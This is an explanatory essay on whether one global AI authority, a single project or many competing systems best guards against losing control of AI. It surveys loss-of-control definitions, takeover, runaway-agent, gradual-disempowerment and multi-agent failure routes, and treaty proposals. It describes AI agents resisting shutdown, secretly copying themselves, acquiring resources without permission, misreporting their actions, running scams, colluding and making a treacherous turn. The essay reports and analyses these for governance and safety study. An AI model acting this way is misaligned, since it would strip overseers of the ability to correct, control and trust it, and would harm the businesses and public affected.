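# One globally governed AI system or many competing ones, and the risk of losing control

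## What "one system" or "many" can mean, and what losing control is

Companies in the United States and China are building AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and many researchers fear that people could lose control of them. Those who share this fear disagree about the remedy. Some want one worldwide authority over AI, or a single project that builds all the most advanced systems. Others want many competing systems that keep each other in check. Still others expect companies and states to keep competing, and want them to slow down together.

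Much of the disagreement comes from how people use words. Two people can both call for "one global system" and want incompatible things. They can also agree on every detail of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. "One system" and "loss of control" are harder to define than the following terms. Advanced AI is general-purpose AI at least as capable as the strongest systems of 2026. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

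### Four meanings of "one system"

The most literal meaning of "one system" is one AI that dominates all the others. A developer could get there through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Some people would welcome this as long as the right side held the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists strategies that others have proposed, including racing ahead while slowing opponents down. A politician who favors this strategy may be happy for an American AI to dominate the world, and may therefore refuse to build it jointly with China or to sign a treaty that limits it.

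The phrase can also mean a single development project, in which one organisation, probably under several governments, does all the frontier work (the work on the most capable models) and so has nobody to race against. Scher and colleagues list this strategy too. It differs from having one dominant AI, because the people who run the project decide how many AIs it makes. Someone could support a single project because it would be free to build fifty narrow systems and no dominant one.

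A single set of binding rules could also cover every AI developer on Earth while leaving the developers separate, which is what Scher and colleagues want. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training everywhere and restricts research that would get around the cap. They don't propose a joint project for now because they think nobody, including an international body, would know how to align advanced AI with human values. Their plan includes a globally monitored project only as one of the conditions that might eventually let governments lift the restrictions.

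Common rules can allow very different amounts of AI development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that caps only the computing power used for training, and notes that AI would still improve under it because data and algorithms would. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, wants several nonprofit labs, independent of governments, to work together on protecting democracy and human rights and defending against rogue AIs. Strong governance with an international and democratic mandate would bind them all. He wants a network to avoid a single point of failure and too much power in one place. Bengio and Scher et al. both favour common rules, but Bengio would add labs, while the draft treaty would stop existing ones from advancing the frontier.

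In a less familiar sense, "one system" means all the world's interacting AI systems, treated as a single object to be governed. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do) may first arrive as a patchwork of agents, none of them general on its own. In their example, one agent takes an order for a financial report and asks a second to find the market news and company filings. A third pulls the revenue and income figures out of the filings, a fourth runs the code that analyses the trends, and the first writes the summary. No single agent could have produced the report. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in a whole economy of agents that buy skills from one another. One reason to expect this, they argue, is that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs,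 so businesses will keep buying cheaper, more specialised ones.

A patchwork of this kind would have no release date, so nobody could test it before release as a developer can test a single model. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest watching for networks of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would then govern the network as well as its members, with rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Someone persuaded by this can call for one framework covering the entire network and still think a single dominant AI is both unlikely and undesirable.

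### Singletons, and one pole or several

The most general term for unity in this debate is "singleton", which in set theory means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency would at least be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

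A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom uses the term broadly. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count those cultures and their values together as an "agency". He would also count a moral code that everyone found it in their interest to adopt, provided it coordinated behaviour across world society. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do no more than guarantee security, almost unnoticed in daily life. But a world government in the ordinary sense would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

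All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The danger is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have tended to organise on ever larger scales. That reason is an extrapolation from history, and the prediction could take a very long time to come true.

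Most proposals for governing AI worldwide fall well short of a singleton. Finke recommends that states be free to leave a treaty on AI in extraordinary circumstances, at four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. A regime that its strongest members can leave within four months cannot prevent threats to its own supremacy. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues comes closer, because its members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt a superintelligence project in a country that never signed. But two governments would share the highest authority, and either could cause the arrangement to collapse.

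Writers on AI also distinguish between a unipolar world, which has one dominant centre of AI power, and a multipolar world, which has several, none of which can overrule the others. Multipolar worlds range from three or four companies that watch one another closely to millions of agents in an open market. An argument about the first case may fail in the second, if only because four companies can meet and negotiate an agreement. The number of poles also depends on what one counts. If the United States, China and most other states adopted common limits, authority over AI would be fairly concentrated, but dozens of firms might still own and sell AI systems.

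### What counts as losing control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Under this definition, the loss of control can be temporary. The words "adequately" and "potentially" also leave open how severe the results must be. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they ask governments to agree on a shared definition.

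Another limit of RAND's wording is that it refers to *an* AI. In the patchwork scenario, every agent in a large network might stay within its own constraints while the network as a whole did something nobody wanted, and it would be unclear which AI had escaped oversight.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has tried to put grades on the concept. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. They kept the 12 whose damage they could estimate in money. They compared these scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and arrived at three grades:

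- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering and is difficult to contain, but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict grades. Eight of their 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. They set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is $1 billion adjusted for inflation since 2011, when the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners began to treat a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much. Some notorious failures therefore count only as deviations. In one, an AI coding system wiped a production database although its instructions were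 to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

The grades improve on a single vague phrase, but the measurements behind them are weak. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, which in practice measure the same thing. An event that did little economic damage but proved very hard to stop cannot be placed properly on such a graph. The $1.4 billion boundary does not come from the 12 scenarios, the least costly of which comes to about $30 billion. The department also had a lower boundary, $100 million, which it used for hurricanes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that none of their boundaries is exact.

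*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, approaches loss of control as an intelligence service would. It distinguishes indicators, the behaviours to watch for, from indications, the evidence that those behaviours are occurring. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The paper uses five warning levels, above a baseline of zero, to track how far the evidence has progressed.

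| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Normal operation, with no indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications in research or controlled tests only |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
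| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections without effect, harm at scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the framework, Verma explained that reversibility distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4. People can still reverse the situation at Level 3, but that ability may start to break down at Level 4.

A hypothetical incident shows how much these accounts differ. A shipping company uses an AI agent to manage the computers that route its containers. A nightly shutdown keeps interrupting the agent's work, so the agent disables the shutdown. It opens cloud accounts on the company's credit, runs copies of itself there, and leaves all of this out of its daily reports. Engineers notice on the fourth day and take until the ninth to find and close every account. Meanwhile, containers pile up, and the company and its customers lose $300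 million. Nobody dies, and a month later everything runs as before.

Under RAND's definition, people most likely lost control for nine days. Oversight failed to constrain an autonomous system, nobody intended the consequences, and they could have been much worse if the system had affected a hospital network instead of a shipping company. Under Apollo's grades, the incident is a deviation and not a loss of control, because the damage is far below $1.4 billion. It fits that grade poorly, however, since a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain and the hidden copies caused trouble for nine days. If Stix and colleagues had chosen the $100 million threshold, the incident would count as a bounded loss of control.

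The case is hardest to classify under the five levels. The agent resisted shutdown, acquired resources without permission and deceived its operators. The presence of three indicators in a single case, along with concealment and measurable harm, suggests Level 4. But the engineers put everything right, which suggests Level 3 on Verma's test, and as an isolated incident at one company, it looks like Level 2. The levels combine the severity of a case with how common such cases have become, so they work better for tracking the whole field over several years than for judging an incident at one firm.

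In their framework, the institute's Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call loss of control a "hypothetical state" and take no position on the current warning level. But in the Q&A from the same month, Tkeshelashvili describes it as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". Both statements can be true if the first refers to the end point and the second to the process leading there, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the current situation.

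The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, uses a stricter definition. Its 2025 edition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The shipping company would not meet this definition, because its engineers had a way to regain control, though a slow one. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the 2026 edition's definition in a plan for responding once an AI system is already operating outside human control.

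The strict standard for loss of control, that AI acts outside effective human oversight with no clear way to regain it, is the most useful for choosing between one system and many. A company can recover from a nine-day incident without help from a world authority. The case for global arrangements rests on irreversible events and on the fact, which Stix and colleagues stress, that an event in one country could cause a strict loss of control for every country. Lesser incidents still matter, mostly as evidence of how likely the greater ones are.

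### Who builds the most capable AI

In late 2026 a few American companies are in front, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind and make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, assuming existing trends continue. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They thought that if both countries paused and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

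The world is multipolar at present, but only a handful of companies in two countries are near the frontier. Open-weight models let more people use and alter a capable system, but they don't increase the number who can build one. Somani and colleagues warn that such models are hard to monitor because anyone can modify them with little oversight. How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how AI changes AI research. If progress continues at roughly its present pace, the follower reaches the leader's current level seven months later. If AI systems take over the research that produces more capable AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, the leader might be able to turn those seven months into a decisive strategic advantage.

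## How people could lose control of AI

The shipping company whose agent hid copies of itself lost $300 million and then recovered. Several more things would have to go wrong in turn for an incident like that to become irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one such sequence: an AI does something hazardous, the effects reach the real world and spread, attempts to intervene fail, the harm becomes civilisation-wide, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own evidence. If agents sometimes disable shutdowns, that supports the start of the sequence, but it is weak evidence that nobody could stop them a month later.

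Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is the capacity of AI systems at time t to do things with serious consequences, and C_control(t) is the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is only shorthand. The gap may widen and still leave a good margin of safety, or it may already be too wide when it stops growing.

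STAMP, a method from safety-critical industries, offers a more practical way to examine where control fails. In STAMP, a controller keeps a process within set limits. It needs a rule for deciding what to do, an accurate picture of the process, a means of acting on it and sensors that report back. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to systems that contain AI. In the shipping case, the engineers lost a means of acting when the agent disabled the nightly shutdown, and its incomplete reports gave them a false picture. But control can also fail when no part is broken. Barrett and colleagues stress that AIs could create a hazard even if every one operated exactly as its developers trained it. So far they have worked through only a simple arrangement with one controller. They have not fully covered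 systems with many agents, AI that improves itself, or cases in which nobody is the controller, and the worst scenarios all involve at least one of these.

The International AI Safety Report calls loss of control active when an AI undermines the people who oversee it, and passive when people stop overseeing it. A takeover by one system or an outbreak of runaway agents would be active. Gradual disempowerment would be mostly passive, and harmful interactions between AIs could be either. Deliberate misuse is not in itself loss of control, because a person still directs the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats misuse as a separate cause of risk.

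### One system gains a decisive advantage

A misaligned AI may seek power and resources because they are useful for almost any goal, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains. It may also appear aligned in training, while its developers can easily correct it, and then show other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough. Grey and Segerie describe this as a treacherous turn.

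The AI would still need an advantage over everyone else, and recursive self-improvement might provide one. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, the company he runs. If AI makes the leader's research ten times faster while the follower's pace stays the same, a seven-month lead gives the leader time to make roughly the progress that would previously have taken it six years.

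Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, made by people who favour a race, that such a lead turns into world domination. In this argument, large groups of AIs automate most labour and speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting massive economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. Its proponents usually have in mind a state that controls its AI, but the argument works just as well for an AI that nobody controls, provided that the mismatch in its goals has survived testing and that it can get computers, money and people willing to act for it.

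People permanently lose the ability to correct an AI once it can defeat everyone who might oppose it, but their last practical chance to correct it probably comes earlier. If the AI does most of the research on its successors and most of the checking, its developers can only discover a problem by relying on work done by the AI they should suspect.

It is doubtful whether a lead in research would translate into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely. Whoever gained six years' worth of research would still have to build factories and power stations and test weapons, and rivals who saw the lead opening up would have time to steal the technology or attack the data centres. These obstacles make an overnight takeover much less likely, but they are less reassuring if the AI can wait, or if its owners build the factories for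 it because the factories are profitable.

A world authority could block this route if it limited training before any system became capable enough, but it would have to act before anyone had seen the danger. A single project would have no competitors to rush it, but if its AI were misaligned, there might be no other AI strong enough to resist. With many developers, the others might contain a rogue system as long as it was only slightly more capable than their own systems and those systems did not share its faults. But the developers would also be racing each other, and states that believed the winner would dominate them might start a war to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war as a separate catastrophic risk.

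### Agents that nobody can recall

AI agents could also escape control without dominating anyone, if they were harder to remove than to copy. In September 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks it could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI became more powerful, but he does not claim that people could never get rid of it.

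Whether people can contain AI agents that copy themselves depends mostly on how fast the copies spread and how fast defenders can find and remove them. If a million copies are running and defenders shut down 99% of them in a day, ten thousand remain. If those double every day, there are more than a million again a week later. For an outbreak to last, the agents need machines to run on, ways to obtain more without permission, and some tendency to keep going when people try to stop them. They do not need superintelligence or a plan to rule anyone. Once copies spread faster than defenders can remove them, ordinary correction fails. People could still turn off large parts of the internet, but hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it, so a government might reasonably decide that a shutdown would do more harm than the agents.

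*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a fictional outbreak that defenders stop. A user tells an AI agent called Nova to make fast profits, and it copies itself to rented servers in several countries with weak enforcement. The copies share a memory and run scams. Researchers at a nonprofit notice that the wording of several scams resembles Nova's, and the developer, US Cyber Command and the large cloud companies shut the servers down together. By then the copies have made about $140,000. The defenders succeed because someone recognises the copies while they are still few and the companies that own the machines cooperate. Since the story is invented, it is not evidence of how often defenders would succeed.

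The best reason to doubt that an outbreak would last is hardware. The most capable models run on specialised chips, mostly in large data centres whose owners can cut off a customer. Hijacked home computers would run such a model badly or not at all, and defenders also have AI. But this protection weakens as developers find ways to compress capable models into smaller ones. Özcan and colleagues describe a scenario in which even phones run capable models, and people can no longer take back a dangerous open-weight model because its weights are all over the internet.

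Nova's copies were in several jurisdictions, so an authority that could order shutdowns everywhere would have helped, though much less once copies had reached machines whose owners didn't know about them. A single project would leave fewer places for an outbreak to begin. But if everyone relied on that project's model, the AI guarding the world's networks would be the same model as the AI attacking them, with the same blind spots. Having many developers would make defences more varied, but an outbreak could also start in more places. Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so care by one company would not be enough to prevent an outbreak.

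### Decisions handed over one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI ever rebels. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well today because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP goes to labour. Even a dictatorship cannot entirely ignore its citizens if it relies on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it.

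AI could remove institutions' dependence on people, and competition would give institutions a reason to let it. For example, a bank whose staff review every loan its AI recommends might take two days to decide, while a rival that lets its AI decide alone answers in a minute. The first bank would lose customers until it dropped the review. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on states, since a country that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. Meanwhile, firms and individuals stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, so fewer people would be able to take over the work again.

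The economy might grow quickly even as people lose control. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. According to the paper, much of the protection has to come after development, from how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs, and even a flawless safety test at the laboratory would not replace it.

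Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments can restrain the economy and voters can restrain governments, but that influence also runs the other way. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, its citizens rely more than ever on a government that no longer depends on them. Governments that live on oil revenue can already become less answerable to their people because they don't need their taxes. All these institutions also face the same incentive to automate, so there may be none still working well enough to correct the others.

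It is hard to say when the process becomes irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. By that test, the bank has lost nothing permanently as long as it could rehire loan officers and stay in business. People would find it much harder to regain control of a country where strikes do no economic damage, the government doesn't need their taxes, and automated police carry out orders that human officers might have refused.

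Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that reinforces the danger, and none that slows it. They depict a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Real people interpret a new technology, form movements for and against it, and act on what they expect. Just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of extremely powerful AI could set off a political upheaval before that AI exists. Jedlička calls this upheaval a social singularity.

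Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice that they were losing control and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that AI might make coordination among people harder. Neither they nor those who expect people to resist estimate how strong the resistance or the opposing pressure would be. The outcome probably depends largely on timing, because protest works best while governments and employers still need the protesters. A backlash might therefore stop the process only if it came early. Conflict would not necessarily reduce the risk, because a frightened country might restrict AI or might automate its army faster.

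Rivalry drives the displacement of people by AI, so many competing systems would make it worse. A single development project would change little, because one perfectly obedient model, sold to every bank and ministry, could displace people as quickly as fifty models from different makers. A world authority could in principle let everyone slow down together, for instance by requiring human judges and human officers in every country. But the authority would also have reasons to automate its own work, and if it stopped answering to people, they would have no other authority to turn to.

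### Obedient systems and an outcome nobody chose

Several AIs could each do what its owner wants and together produce a result none of the owners wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way, like two self-driving cars that both give way and then both pull out. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

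Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, so their tests reveal little about failures that arise when systems interact. Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that make these failures more likely. Some are familiar from human affairs, such as private information and the difficulty of making promises that others believe. Others come from the structure of the group. An error that is harmless in one agent can compound as it passes through a network. Agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops, and a group can acquire goals or capabilities that none of its members has.

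Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how people could lose control of the entire world economy. Technology companies sell software that automates management. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all firms adopt it. The most automated firms, in construction, utilities, materials and manufacturing, trade mainly with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is hard to show in court that they harm anybody. They stop using ordinary money because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow what they do. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the web uses up things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

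Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineering becomes automated before management. In another, the banks keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and the stricter countries give in. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade one person to stay behind. Likewise, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the production web, because a competitor would take that company's place.

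In the story, people recognise the danger too late. By then, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. In one version, governments could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

One objection to this story is that it describes ordinary misalignment. An AI manager that truly served its shareholders would warn them that the company was helping to destroy their water supply, and would seek an agreement with other companies to stop. Critch gives this objection some support by describing the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training that rewarded productive business practices. But each board may have told its AI to act without consulting the board, because consultation would make the company too slow to compete. Every AI would then be obeying its board, and every board would wish the others would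 slow down, but none could slow down first without falling behind. Hammond and colleagues likewise hold that aligned agents can still come into conflict if the people they serve have diverging interests. The dispute therefore depends on whether AIs that faithfully represent their owners would also be good at making agreements between them. If they were, solving alignment would solve most of this problem as well.

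An authority that set common rules for how agents deal with one another could reduce competitive pressure, and Critch thinks that less competitive ways of interacting are probably as necessary as well-aligned agents. If a single project developed all the agents, the firms using them would still compete. These failures are possible only because there are many systems. Collusion could also undermine the common hope that AIs will keep watch on each other, and Hammond and colleagues list it among the ways such safety schemes could fail.

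### How the arrangements compare

Only a single authority could help against all four routes, but it might act too late or stop answering to people. The entries below are judgements about likely effects, assuming each arrangement works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Route | Correction fails when | One authority | One project | Many systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | The AI can defeat all opposition | Helps if it limits training in time | Ends the race, but may leave no rival able to resist | Rivals may contain it if they are close behind, but they race |
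| Runaway agents | Copies spread faster than defenders remove them | Helps with shutdowns across borders | Fewer sources, shared blind spots | More sources, more varied defences |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions no longer need people | Could slow everyone, or automate itself | Little effect | Worse, because rivalry drives it |
| Interaction failures | Stopping the network would cut off necessities | Helps if it sets rules for dealings between agents | Little effect while users compete | Worse, unless the AIs bargain well |

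### Speed and concentration

The table leaves out how fast AI improves, which the number of developers does not determine. Özcan and colleagues chart their five scenarios by the speed of progress and the concentration of development. In "The Plateau", progress slows because developers run out of good training data, and smaller, cheaper models spread to many communities. In "Big AI", development is more concentrated, but progress is not much faster. By mid-2027, three American companies hold about 85% of the world market for advanced AI, and they care more about keeping customers than about raw capability. In "Diplomacy", progress is rapid because AI speeds up its own improvement, and several companies in the United States and China compete. The remaining two scenarios involve geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI.

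The endings further separate the pace of progress from the concentration of development. "The Plateau" can end with a sudden breakthrough that an open-weight developer matches four months later, so capability both jumps and spreads. In one ending of "Diplomacy", development is concentrated in a few licensed companies, and the countries that signed the treaty set the pace by voting each year on how capable the companies' models may become.

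Five invented scenarios can't show how often these combinations would occur, and Özcan and colleagues say they have not defined the two axes precisely. The axes may also affect each other. For instance, recursive self-improvement could turn a fast leader into the only serious developer. But the scenarios make it plausible that a single project could move recklessly fast and that a dozen companies could move slowly.

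A takeover is more likely if one developer pulls ahead faster than others can follow, and runaway agents are more dangerous if they improve faster than the defences against them. Gradual disempowerment can happen without either of these. In one ending of "Big AI", agents do about 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy by 2029, although people still set their objectives. In the other, the dominant companies force the European Union to weaken its rules by threatening to withdraw their services. The public has by then lost much of its power to refuse the companies' demands, but people still run the companies, so this is not yet loss of control to AI.

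## The case for one global authority

People who want a worldwide authority over AI mostly worry about takeovers and runaway agents, because in those cases one careless developer could do irreversible harm to everyone. Many want governments to agree on a binding limit that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Others want a single development project, run by one government or several, though someone who supports the limit could still fear such a project.

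### The argument for a worldwide limit

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, gives a short version of the argument. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, and the article appeared in Persuasion, the online magazine that carries Francis Fukuyama's column. The argument needs three premises:

1. One uncontrolled superintelligence, anywhere, would endanger everyone.
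2. No developer can yet guarantee control of a superintelligence.
3. No state can safely stop by itself while others carry on.

If all three are true, every state has a selfish reason to want a limit that binds the others, and to accept the same limit for itself.

Miotti argues that the danger would be worldwide because a superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, whereas a nuclear weapon does nothing until a human uses it. It would therefore matter little which country built the superintelligence. A ban that most countries obeyed would not be enough. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a few states might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway, so the others would have to monitor and enforce the ban strictly.

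The claim that one laboratory's mistake could be a catastrophe for everyone is much more plausible for some AI systems than for others. If a rogue AI were only slightly more capable than its rivals, they might contain it. Most people who want a limit therefore want it to apply to superintelligence, or to research that could lead to it, and not to today's AI products.

On control, Miotti points out that engineers grow AI systems from data rather than writing them line by line, so they cannot say how the systems work inside. He quotes Amodei's remark that people understand maybe 3% of what happens inside AI models. Nobody could have measured that figure, but the remark is striking from the head of an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives two further reasons for concern in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote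 up. The first is the risk of a treacherous turn, which tests might not reveal in advance. The second is that safety may take time, so a developer going at top speed may have no way to make an aligned superintelligence, just as nobody can make a safe car while spending nothing on seat belts.

Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. The premise that nobody can guarantee control holds on either estimate, and even a 5% chance of doom would be a serious risk.

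In 2024, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, compared this kind of worry to demanding to know in 1925 how to control airliners that carried hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody had invented the jet engine yet. Engineers later made jets extremely safe through decades of careful refinement.

The comparison is partly right, because engineers do learn most from real machines, and a long halt before anyone has built the relevant kind of AI could waste much of the time gained. But refinement works only if people can see each failure and are still able to fix it. After a plane crash, investigators are still alive to find the cause. If Kokotajlo is right about hidden failures, the first unmistakable failure of a superintelligence might also be the last one that people could do anything about. Dangerous AI is also less hypothetical now than jets were in 1925. Kokotajlo's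 interviewer at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recalled that in July 2026 AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations.

The argument for an international authority rests on the claim that no state can stop AI development alone. If the United States stopped and China did not, the danger would still come from China, somewhat later. Kokotajlo nevertheless now thinks the first step should be national. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow them too, and that China may be more willing to accept rules the United States already follows. This makes it safer for the United States to slow down for a while, but it does not make a ten-year halt safe, because Chinese developers could do their own research once they had nothing new to copy.

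Miotti cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. He writes that people once thought nonproliferation was hopeless, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested bombs after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the world survived because countries can own bombs without using them in war. If one uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to ruin everyone, a ban with that record would have failed three times. Kokotajlo points to a difference that helps the case for a treaty. A country's own AI might turn on it, while its warheads are very unlikely to, so each government has a reason for restraint regardless of what its rivals do.

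Governments have so far responded with weaker measures. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks, and the White House introduced voluntary reviews of AI models before release. The White House later imposed export controls to keep foreigners from using Mythos and a scaled-back version of it. Miotti objects that such measures treat AI as a dangerous tool and would not stop a company from building something that nobody can control. He thinks governments could police a ban because so few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Better algorithms and smaller hardware may make a ban unenforceable within a few years, so he wants a treaty soon.

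### How much to ban, and for how long

Supporters of a limit agree on less than their slogans suggest. In autumn 2025, as Miotti recounts, people as far apart as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin (2026) writes in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the call, wants the prohibition to last until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. Safety and public support are separate conditions, so a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would still be illegal if the public didn't want it.

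The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop much more. Its staff do not know when developers might pass a point of no return, so under their draft agreement states would halt all work that pushes the frontier of general AI. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last for decades, because the science of safe AI is immature and today's neural networks are hard to interpret. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposed an international body to monitor developers and enforce the limits on training and research. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the institute's researchers wrote for the same book's website, is meant to be illustrative, and they admit that they are not well versed in international law.

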